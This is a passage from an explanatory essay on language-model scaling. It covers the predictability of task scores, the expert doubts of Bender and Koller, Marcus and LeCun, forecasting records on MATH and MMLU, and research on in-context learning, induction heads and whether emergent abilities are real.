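Researchers disagree about how often the curve is smooth. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) fitted a simple formula, score = p·exp(−loss) + q, to six English tasks, where exp(−loss) is a kind of average of the probabilities the model gave to correct tokens. The formula accounted for 84% to 99.6% of the variation in scores. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed data from two earlier projects and found no predictable law in more than half of the cases. Scores sometimes jumped, sometimes fell and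 sometimes showed no trend. Using different training text, or measuring loss on different text, could also change the law.

The broader survey is better evidence of how a new task is likely to behave, because a set of six tasks could easily include only ones that scale predictably, and fitting known scores is easier than predicting new ones. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that their two data sources may share hidden biases and that better measurement could make more tasks predictable.

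Training after pretraining also makes task scores harder to predict. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that fine-tuning can shift these scores substantially without changing pretraining compute, so a law based on that compute won't account for the effect. Researchers have tried predicting loss first and then scores from loss, or identifying groups of tasks that scale predictably.

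*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to forecast accuracy instead of using a fixed formula. The network receives a model's accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens rather than their average. Across 66 tasks, its predictions had a mean error of 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped formula, and it also worked on tasks and model families it had not trained on. That mean could still include a few large misses. The network also relies on earlier scores, so it has little to extrapolate from if every model so far has scored at chance on a task.

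## What experts expected of larger models, and what happened

Researchers can use scaling laws to forecast how well a larger model will predict the next word. Many doubted that better prediction would amount to understanding or reasoning, and several published their doubts before the results were known. From 2021 onwards, forecasters gave numerical estimates of what language models would achieve by particular dates. They mostly underestimated performance on written tests, while some well-known predictions about driverless cars and radiology were too optimistic.

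### The argument that text cannot give meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made the most careful case that a model cannot learn language from text alone. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between forms and something outside language. They write this relation as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker intends to communicate with it. To understand an expression is to work out i from e. Because a language model's training text contains many examples of e but none of i, they conclude that no model trained only to predict text can learn the relation, whatever its design and however much text it has.

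They illustrate this with an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. The octopus knows no English but is very good at spotting patterns. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of them, a woman, in the other's place. It can manage small talk. When she sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can only reply with vague encouragement, because it has never learned what "coconut" refers to. When a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus has no useful answer.

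Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and got useless advice. They also asked it five times to complete "Three plus five equals". It never produced eight, and they argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model. That prediction failed in May 2020, two months before they presented the paper, when OpenAI reported that GPT-3 added two-digit numbers with 100% accuracy if the prompt included worked examples. GPT-3 was trained only to predict text, so it was a pure language model by their definition.

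Their main thesis is much harder to test. They write that if translation programs that had never seen a translated sentence became as accurate as those that had, this would seem to contradict them, but one could instead conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Given that reply, no translation score could refute the thesis. They also expect a text-trained system to fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", but they don't say how sensitive, so a model that passes one test can always be given a harder one.

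Bender and Koller's thesis also covers only models that learn from form alone. They concede that program code may supply some meaning when it includes tests that pair inputs with expected outputs. Companies usually train chatbots further on human feedback, and often on images, so a chatbot's good advice about bears would not count against the thesis.

Other experts took this position seriously. *To Dissect an Octopus*, a commentary on the debate, notes that the paper won the award for best paper on the conference's theme. But the paper's argument was about what training could achieve in principle, and the philosopher Rothschild doubts that people can foresee much about these systems through such arguments. He writes that in practice, the only way to find out how a complex AI system will work is to build it.

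### Marcus on symbols and reliability

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of neural networks, raised a more practical objection in 2018. He wrote in *Deep Learning* that the method "may well be approaching a wall", as he had anticipated in 2012. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Case Against Deep-Learning Hype* (2018), he listed ten obstacles, including the method's need for large amounts of data and its poor generalization, and warned that overselling it could bring on another AI winter, a collapse in enthusiasm and funding.

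Marcus's best-known version of the argument is *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an essay published in Nautilus in March 2022. Conventional software uses rules to manipulate symbols, which are codes that stand for things. A rule such as x = y + 2 works for every value of y, including values that nobody has tried. Marcus argues that a neural network instead estimates an answer from its similarity to examples it has seen, so it does well on cases that fall between those examples but poorly on anything really new.

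He gave several examples. In a 2021 contest, a program built entirely on symbols beat the best deep learning entries by about 3 to 1 at NetHack, a computer game that generates a new dungeon every time so players can't memorize it. When GPT-3 was asked to continue a story in which someone adds a spoonful of grape juice to cranberry juice, it wrote that the person drank it and died. A Tesla in self-driving mode failed to recognize a person holding a stop sign in the middle of the road.

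Marcus also objected that scaling laws measure how well models predict words, not how well they comprehend them, and that these laws are only observations, which might stop holding. He thought deep learning might already be running into limits, because models larger than GPT-3 had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He recommended hybrids that combine neural networks with symbolic methods, and counted AlphaGo as one because of its search procedure.

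The essay fared badly as a forecast about reasoning, and no AI winter followed. Less than four months after it was published, the best score on the mathematics test MATH rose from about 7% to 50%. A year after the essay, GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU's exam questions.

His advice to build hybrid systems held up better. In August 2023, researchers reported that a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs scored 84.3% on MATH, compared with 69.6% for the best system without that help. Models trained to reason at length later passed 84.3% without tools, so symbolic tools were useful but not necessary to reach that score.

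Other parts of his case are hard to judge. Marcus wrote in the essay that deep learning "may" be reaching its limits, which is difficult to refute. He later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Nobody can test that claim until people agree on what counts as AGI and how much a developer may add besides scale. In *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, he also pointed to easy word problems that GPT models still got wrong more than three years after his first complaints. Such examples show that a model makes mistakes, but not how often or whether the rate is falling.

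### LeCun on physical common sense

Yann LeCun, whose early networks read cheques, supported neural networks but doubted that text could teach them enough about the physical world. In a January 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he asked why a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice when a program cannot do so with millions of simulated hours. He answered that the teenager already knows how objects behave, and so doesn't need to drive off a cliff to learn not to. Babies acquire this knowledge mostly by watching. LeCun called learning to fill in missing words "unbelievably successful", but said that nobody had managed to make the same approach work with video. Unlike Marcus, he thought it quite possible that intelligence is just a particular kind of statistics.

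He put figures on the argument in a later interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, 50 times as much data as a language model's training text. That text is about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which he estimated would take a person 170,000 years to read. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because what the eye receives changes little from one moment to the next, while text is a condensed record of what people found worth writing down. People blind from birth also learn how objects behave, though partly through touch.

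LeCun's best-known example was that when someone pushes a table, an object lying on it moves too. He thought that no text explains this, and that even a distant successor to GPT-3 would never learn it from text. Within about a year, language models were answering questions like this correctly. The example was a poor choice because a model doesn't need a sentence about that situation if it can combine what thousands of stories, manuals and physics problems imply about objects resting on other objects.

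His broader claim, quoted by Citi Newsroom, is that systems trained purely on text have no understanding of the underlying reality. No number of correct answers would disprove this claim, or Bender and Koller's thesis. His comparison with the teenage driver has held up better, because it concerns how much practice a program needs, which engineers can measure. The companies that run driverless taxis have needed far more than 20 hours of driving to develop them.

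### What language researchers believed in 2022

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) helps show how common the doubts in prominent critics' essays were. In May and June 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the team asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers can handle human language, whether they agreed with contested statements. They report the answers of 327 people who had recently published at least two papers at the field's main conferences, about 5% of all those who qualified.

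One survey statement was that existing techniques, scaled up with the data and compute that could exist this century, would be enough to solve any important practical problem in NLP. Only 17% of respondents agreed, but on average respondents guessed that 47% of their colleagues would. This gap was the largest for any statement in the survey.

The survey's format may explain some of the gap. Respondents chose from five ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%, and people with no idea would tend to choose the middle one, which pulls the average toward 50%. But respondents also guessed 12 to 19 points too low on three statements that favoured linguistics or expert knowledge, which 50%, 51% and 61% of them agreed with. The middle range would have been almost right for two of those statements, so choosing it doesn't explain why the guesses were too low. Respondents did overestimate their colleagues' faith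 in scale. People who now remember the whole field believing in scaling by 2022 may be remembering the public discussion instead of what most researchers thought.

The 83% who did not agree with the statement may still have expected larger models to keep improving, since a single important problem that needed a new technique would make it false. In fact, 57% agreed that recent large models were significant steps toward AGI. On Bender and Koller's question, 51% thought that some model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense, including 61% in the United States and 31% in Europe. Only 36% thought that text-only tests could measure understanding, so many researchers on both sides must have doubted that benchmark scores would settle the question.

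Americans made up 58% of the respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's main association, and 37% of respondents had heard of the survey through Twitter. Some answers can eventually be tested. For example, 61% thought it likely that at least one of the five most-cited systems in 2030 would draw clearly on recent linguistics or cognitive science.

### The forecasts for MATH and MMLU

In a contest that Steinhardt commissioned in 2021, professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted scores on four benchmarks. The best score on MATH was then 6.9%. The test's creators had found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and had written that substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as scale. The forecasters predicted that the best score in June 2022 would be 12.7%, and considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The actual score was 50.3%. On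 MMLU, they predicted a rise from 44% to 57.1%, but the score reached about 68%, which they had also considered very unlikely.

The forecasters' predictions were closer on the other two benchmarks. Networks improved somewhat faster than predicted at recognizing actions in video, and somewhat more slowly at classifying images subtly altered to mislead them. The slower progress on altered images fits Marcus's complaint that networks handle unfamiliar inputs badly.

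On 30 June 2022, which happened to be the day the forecasts came due, Google researchers announced that a language model called Minerva had scored 50.3% on MATH. If they had waited until July, the best score at the deadline would still have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have seemed too optimistic. Their forecast for 2025 would still have been too low, because they had predicted just over 50% and Minerva reached that level three years early. Minerva's developers had given it further training on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text, so the creators of MATH were partly right that scale alone would not be enough.

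Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range forecasters could express, which may have made them look more confident than they were. But Steinhardt had also paid for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, whose members could express any distribution they liked. They gave about a 25% chance that the best score would be above 50.3% even in 2026. Eli Lifland later called his own published forecast for 2022 quite poor.

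Machine-learning researchers would probably have predicted progress on MATH less accurately than the forecasters did. Steinhardt had been surprised by how much progress the forecasters expected, and he believed he expected more than most of his colleagues did. The Planned Obsolescence blog, which examined whether experts had been surprised, found no similar predictions from other researchers.

The next round of forecasts was more accurate. In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, when the best scores turned out to be 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. He had given a 41% chance of a lower MATH score and a 66% chance of a lower MMLU score, so neither result surprised him. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but again badly underestimated the MMLU score. Their median estimate was 72.5%, although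 Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two published methods should already give 74.2%.

Steinhardt also checked his reasoning against what had happened. He had identified most of the sources of improvement but had forgotten that developers would train larger models on more data as well. Two questions are too few to establish anyone's skill, but they suggest that forecasters can correct much of the error by watching forecasts fail for a year and making a habit of listing the specific improvements available.

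### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, 169 people in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made forecasts about threats to humanity and the technologies behind them. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record of prediction. By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, a summary by the organizers, the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results. QuALITY tests the understanding of long passages. The last row refers to AI systems that performed at gold-medal level in July 2025.

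| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

With the threshold for a surprise set at a probability of 10%, the superforecasters had three surprises and the experts had one. At 5%, the superforecasters had one and the experts had none. The experts were therefore too cautious, but the Olympiad result was the only one they had considered really improbable. Some experts also had useful recent news, because Minerva appeared at about the time participants submitted their first forecasts. The superforecasters' first estimates for MATH did not take it into account.

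The same participants expected too much of climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost about $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about a thirtieth of what superforecasters had predicted and a sixtieth of what experts had predicted. General pessimism about technology therefore cannot explain the low forecasts for AI. Across all the resolved questions, individuals in both groups were no more accurate than a formula that extended the current trend, partly because many of the quantities changed slowly.

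### Researcher surveys and the expert panel

AI Impacts has repeatedly asked machine-learning researchers when AI will reach particular milestones. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the answers from 2016 were reasonably well calibrated overall, but language and programming advanced faster than expected, while games and robotics advanced more slowly. The answers from mid-2022 were less accurate. Researchers thought it would take years for AI to write a high-school history essay or to answer easily searchable factual questions better than an expert. The blog judged that ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months, though the second judgment is open to dispute because it depends on which expert and which questions are chosen.

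In the next survey, which AI Impacts conducted in late 2023 and published in 2024, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than the date in the 2022 survey. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told a US Senate committee in 2023 that ChatGPT had surprised him and many others. His testimony agrees with the surveys, but he was recalling his surprise after the fact.

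The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is made up of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025, the institute asked the panel to predict the best score any model would reach on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

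The apparent four years of progress in a few weeks is based on a score from only 15 problems. A reader commented on the report that the best four earlier models had solved one problem each, and three different ones between them, while GPT-5.2 solved five. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would get at least five out of 15 right about 5% of the time by luck, and developers test many models, which makes it more likely that one of them will get such a score. The forecast was too low under the question's rules, but the score is weaker evidence that the experts misjudged AI than the headline figures suggest.

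In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters to predict the longest software task that a model would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Length was measured by the time a human expert needs. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May the research organization METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This is an early sign of another underestimate, but more than seven months of the year remained and the forecasts could still prove right. The panel's longer-range forecasts will take decades to check. Experts gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and their median date, if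 it happens, was 2050.

### Forecasts that were too fast

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now", because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. Marcus wrote in 2022 that AI had not replaced a single radiologist, and that most people now thought medical images were harder for machines than they had seemed. Hinton's advice would have been bad even if programs had come to read many scans as well as doctors do, because a radiologist's job involves more than reading images.

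Driverless cars also arrived later than their promoters said they would. In April 2019, Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million driverless taxis on the road in 2020, but it had none. A car that handles only 95% of junctions correctly is unusable, even though 95% would be an impressive exam score for a model. Marcus made this point in his essay by contrasting driving and medicine with labelling photographs, where an occasional error does little harm. His doubts about reliability in these two industries proved much more accurate than his doubts about reasoning did on mathematics benchmarks.

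Some optimistic forecasts were too vague to prove wrong. In 2016, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng said that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person under a second, "either now or in the near future", but he gave no date.

Forecasters can also overestimate how fast purely digital work will progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described extremely rapid progress toward superhuman AI. In February 2026, two of its authors, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, graded its predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had forecast. At that rate, changes expected within 12 months take about 18. Lifland had made a much larger error in the opposite direction in 2021, when he expected far too little progress on MATH.

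### Whether related errors count separately

Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave four results low probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%, but the results were not independent. A system that can win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, for example, will almost certainly do well on MATH too. If the least likely result more or less guarantees the others, the chance of all four can be as high as 2.3%. Multiplying the probabilities as if they were independent gives about 1 in 32,000, which could overstate the superforecasters' failure by a factor of about 700.

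Statisticians have a rule of thumb for this. If the errors on n questions all have correlation r with one another, they carry about as much information as

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent errors. With four questions and a correlation of 0.8, that is about 1.2. Nobody has measured the correlation for these questions, but it is probably high, because the forecasts had at least one cause in common. Both groups in the tournament expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million. Planned Obsolescence, writing in 2023, expected the largest run to pass $1 billion by 2025. Anyone who underestimates spending will tend to underestimate every benchmark that improves with compute.

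However, the forecasting errors did not all have the same cause. In the 2021 contest, the MMLU score came from Chinchilla's better balance of model size and training data, while the MATH score depended on Minerva's extra mathematical training, so a forecaster could have foreseen one development and missed the other.

Errors spread over several years are more informative than errors on several benchmarks in the same year, because forecasters have had time to learn from the earlier ones. Hypermind's forecasters underestimated MMLU scores in 2022 and again in 2023. By the time the superforecasters in the tournament made their final forecasts, they knew how badly others had forecast MATH scores, but their own forecasts were still too low. Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd saw the same evidence and corrected for it. Counted this way, the forecasting record up to 2025 contains perhaps two or three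 separate surprises about the speed of progress in language models, far fewer than the number of benchmarks that forecasters got wrong.

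## In-context learning and the dispute over sudden abilities

GPT-3's success at two-digit addition, once it had been given a few worked sums, is an example of in-context learning, in which a model does a new task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same. Here is a prompt for a word puzzle:

```
ningmor = morning
dengar = garden
dowwin = window
dlecan =
```

A prompt might list words with their first three letters moved to the end, each followed by the original word, and finish with "dlecan". A reader soon sees the pattern, and a language model that picks it up continues with "candle". The model was not trained on the puzzle, and it keeps nothing it picked up once the prompt is gone.

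### What GPT-3 could do

In 2020, people usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning a separate copy of it on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tried to do without this step. They trained GPT-3 and seven smaller models, the smallest with 125 million parameters, on the same amount of text. They tested the models with an instruction alone (zero-shot), with one worked example (one-shot), and with as many examples as would fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). The table gives some of GPT-3's scores, in percent.

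| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing symbols inserted into a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 | – |
| Undoing a rotation of a word's letters | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 | – |
| Reversing a word's letters | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | – |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Natural Questions (finer points of fact) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
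| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |

The word puzzles are the best evidence that GPT-3 learned something from its prompt. They are unlikely to appear in ordinary text, and the model could hardly solve them from instructions alone. Examples helped much less with trivia, presumably because they can't supply missing facts. GPT-3 still beat a system on TriviaQA that was fine-tuned for such questions and could look up documents. To check whether GPT-3 had memorized the answers to its arithmetic test, the team searched its training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17.

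Brown and colleagues quote another 2020 paper, which noted that doubling the size of a model had recently improved the LAMBADA score by only 1.5% and concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". GPT-3 then beat the record by 8 points without any examples. With examples, even a 2.7-billion-parameter version beat the previous record holder, which had 17 billion. The examples showed the model that the answer was always a single word that ended the passage, which the instructions had not made clear. The doubters had therefore underestimated scale, and had also missed an easy improvement, adding examples, that had little to do with scale.

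Larger models generally made better use of examples. The few-shot format raised GPT-3's LAMBADA score by 10 points but lowered the smallest model's by almost 20. GPT-3 still fell well short of fine-tuned systems on some tests. It averaged 71.8 on SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, compared with 89.0 for the best fine-tuned system.

### How much of this was unexpected

*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), written within a year of GPT-3's release, called the model's behaviour surprising and said it had been "mostly absent" in GPT-2. But GPT-2 had shown hints of it. Its developers had filtered foreign languages out of its training text, yet it could translate a little between French and English after seeing only 10 megabytes of French. It also answered questions without fine-tuning, but scored just 4% on Natural Questions. Most people could reasonably have taken that as a reason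 to keep fine-tuning.

OpenAI's team was more hopeful. Because loss fell smoothly as models grew, Brown and colleagues thought it plausible that in-context learning would also improve strongly, and they describe GPT-3 as a test of that hypothesis. They published the hypothesis only together with the result, but it is hard to believe that they would have trained a model ten times larger than any earlier one of its kind unless they thought the hypothesis had a reasonable chance of being right.

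The general idea was also much older. In 2001, Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time and keeps a running memory, on many related tasks. It could then learn a new one from examples in its input, with its weights fixed. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) points out that researchers had also given language models tasks in the form of text before GPT-3. It is therefore too strong to say that nobody foresaw in-context learning. But Hochreiter's team had trained their network to learn from examples, whereas GPT-3 acquired the skill as a by-product of predicting the next token, and few people seem to have expected a skill acquired that way to compete with fine-tuned systems.

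### Induction heads

A transformer moves information between tokens through attention heads. At each position, a head scores every earlier token for relevance and copies information mainly from the highest-scoring ones. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that a simple circuit of two such heads produces most in-context learning. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", with each word as one token.

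1. A head in an early layer copies into each token a record of the token before it. The word "sat" now carries the information that "cat" came just before.
2. At the second "cat", a head in a later layer searches for an earlier token that followed "cat". It finds "sat".
3. That head copies "sat" forward, which makes "sat" a more likely next word. Once the model has written it, the same steps produce "on", and so on.

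The second of these is the induction head. It depends on the record made by the first head, so a model with a single layer can't form this circuit. The circuit also works on random tokens, so it isn't a table of memorized phrases. Olsson and colleagues suggest that similar heads in large models match tokens that are alike but not identical, which would let them continue a pattern without repeating earlier text exactly. In a list of English words with French translations, for example, such a head could attend to the words that followed earlier English words.

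"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In every model studied with more than one layer, most of this advantage appeared during a short period early in training, when induction heads also formed. The change was abrupt enough to leave a visible bump in the training loss. Altering the architecture to change when induction heads could form also changed when the improvement occurred. In small models, disabling the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational, and the researchers acknowledged that something else might have caused both changes.

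Later work partly fills that gap with causal evidence from real language models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) switched off the induction heads in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and tested the models on artificial token sequences. The two smaller models fell to chance and the largest became much worse, while disabling the same number of other heads made little difference. However, predicting artificial sequences is the kind of task on which induction heads ought to matter most.

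Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied how induction heads form in a simplified transformer. Only three of the directions in which training could move the weights accounted for the induction head's appearance. The time it took to appear grew with the square of the input length, so doubling the length roughly quadrupled the time. This is an unusually exact prediction of when a sudden change will occur, though it holds for a minimal task and a modified network.

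### Training data that rewards learning from context

*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) varied the statistics of the training data to find out what makes a model use its context when it could in principle store everything it needs in its weights. In-context learning appeared when items came in bursts, when there were many rare kinds of item, and when an item's meaning could change from one sequence to the next. Ordinary language has all of these properties. An unusual surname may occur ten times in one article and then not again for thousands of pages, so using the article as context improves a model's predictions more than memorizing the name does.

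Depending on their training data, some models learned from context but did not store what they learned in their weights, and others did the reverse. Models could do both when a few items in the data were very common and most were rare, as with words. The same data did not produce in-context learning in recurrent networks. Hochreiter's recurrent network shows that they can learn from context when trained specifically to do so. The transformer therefore seems to matter mainly because it can gain this ability without such training.

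*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) tested transformers on linear regression, a task simple enough to compare a model with the best possible method. Each prompt listed noiseless examples with 20 features. The researchers drew new coefficients at random for every prompt, so the model could not have stored them in its weights. As in the regression behind double descent, each example gives information about one more direction, so the best possible average squared error falls by 1 per example, from 20 to zero. Least squares achieves this, and a transformer trained on such prompts came close.

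So a transformer can carry out something like a statistical procedure just by reading its prompt. *Context Collapse* (2026) reviews later work showing that a transformer can also imitate gradient descent in this way. Neither result establishes that a model trained on ordinary text does the same when given three labelled film reviews. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories of language models, still lists the mechanism of in-context learning as an open question.

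### Wrong labels that did little harm

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) replaced the labels in a model's examples with random ones, so that a glowing film review might be marked negative, and accuracy on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks barely fell. If the model had been learning the task from its examples, the wrong labels should have ruined its performance. Accuracy depended much more on whether the examples showed the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format of an answer. Even random English words in place of the real labels worked better than no labels.

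This suggests that the examples often help a model apply a task it learned in training, but not that they always work this way. GPT-3 could remove inserted symbols 67% of the time with examples and 8% without, a difference that seems hard to explain by the format alone. Later experiments also found that random labels are a weak test, because some are correct by chance. In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google reversed every label, so that positive reviews were marked negative. Large models tended to follow the reversed labels, while small ones kept to the usual meanings. The original result therefore holds best for familiar tasks and for models whose answers change little when the examples contradict their training.

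Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from its prompt or recognizes tasks it learned during training. Later experiments indicate that the answer depends on the task and the size of the model.

### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

Large models made much better use of examples than small ones, so few-shot scores often stayed close to chance over a wide range of sizes and then rose well above it. Wei and colleagues collected dozens of such cases from several companies' models. They called an ability emergent if it was "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from small models.

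GPT-3's models failed almost completely at a set of arithmetic problems, mostly with three-digit numbers, until they reached 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion. On MMLU's exam questions, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better. The threshold for an ability can therefore differ between model families, and Wei and colleagues say that better training data could lower it.

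The most instructive case is Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than chance. Brown and colleagues, who had built GPT-3, suspected the problem was that it reads text only from left to right, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Their diagnosis was reasonable, since the much smaller BERT, which does read in both directions, scored 69.6% after fine-tuning. But they had misjudged what it would take to beat chance. Two years after GPT-3, Google's PaLM, which also reads only from left to right, did so at 540 billion parameters, so greater scale could also overcome the problem, though with far more computation than BERT needed.

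### Smooth progress under all-or-nothing scoring

In the best-known reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of the jumps came from how answers were scored. Suppose an answer has 5 tokens, and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. If a grader accepts only a completely correct answer, the model succeeds with probability p⁵.

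| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

As p rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the model improves a great deal but its score hardly moves. Most of the visible gain comes later, although the number of wrong tokens falls steadily throughout. A small test makes the early progress even harder to see. When p is 0.2, a model answers about one question in 3,000 correctly, so it will more likely than not score zero on a test with 2,000 questions.

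Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored only whole answers, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. When they counted the wrong tokens in the same outputs, it improved smoothly. They also wrote more test questions and found that even the smallest model sometimes got a whole answer right. They acknowledge that real errors are not independent, but accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts.

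Wei and colleagues considered this explanation in 2022 and called it "at best an incomplete explanation", because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a long answer. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring is all-or-nothing too, since a slight rise in the right option's probability can take the model from no credit to full credit. When they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which takes account of the probabilities themselves, the jumps disappeared. They also produced jumps in image networks by giving credit only for classifying several pictures in a row correctly.

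They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language-model tests. Over 92% of the abilities that Wei had marked as emergent there involved just two scoring methods, exact match and multiple choice. That share would be high anyway if most of the tests used those two methods, so it is weaker evidence than it seems. They argue more persuasively that with 220 tests, about 40 scoring methods and about 10 families of models, some combination is likely to show a jump by chance.

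The paper claims only that some of the reported sudden abilities were mirages, and it states explicitly that language models may have real ones. Schaeffer went further, telling Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The experiments support the paper's more limited claim.

### What the reply leaves unexplained

The formula converts p into a score, but a forecaster must still predict p for a particular task and a model that nobody has trained. Wei and colleagues had found that the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved in small models while their scores stayed near chance, and noted that this did not let them predict the model size at which scores would rise sharply. Converting loss into scores remains unreliable for many tasks. Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that other scientists did not think the work had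 fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

The all-or-nothing score is also often the one that people care about. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong token may not run. Even if p rises smoothly from 0.5 to 0.95 as models grow, they become useful within a fairly narrow range of sizes. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "emergent" means. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under a coarse measure but grows steadily under a finer one. It can under Wei and colleagues' definition, but Schaeffer and colleagues require the change to be sharp and unpredictable.

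Small models may also fail a test for reasons unrelated to its subject. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses work by Lu and colleagues, who concluded that the supposedly emergent abilities are a combination of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language. If so, many of the jumps that Wei and colleagues listed may be a single improvement in using prompts, measured on different tests. GPT-3's results on LAMBADA fit this explanation, since the same examples that improved the largest model's performance worsened the smallest's.

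Some changes are abrupt however they are scored. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve at all without a minimum number of layers, which rises with the task's difficulty. The induction circuit also needs a minimum of two layers, and it forms abruptly during training, producing a bump in the loss, a continuous measure. These cases prove that real jumps are possible, but they don't show that the jumps on Wei and colleagues' list were of this kind, because even the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 had 32 layers.

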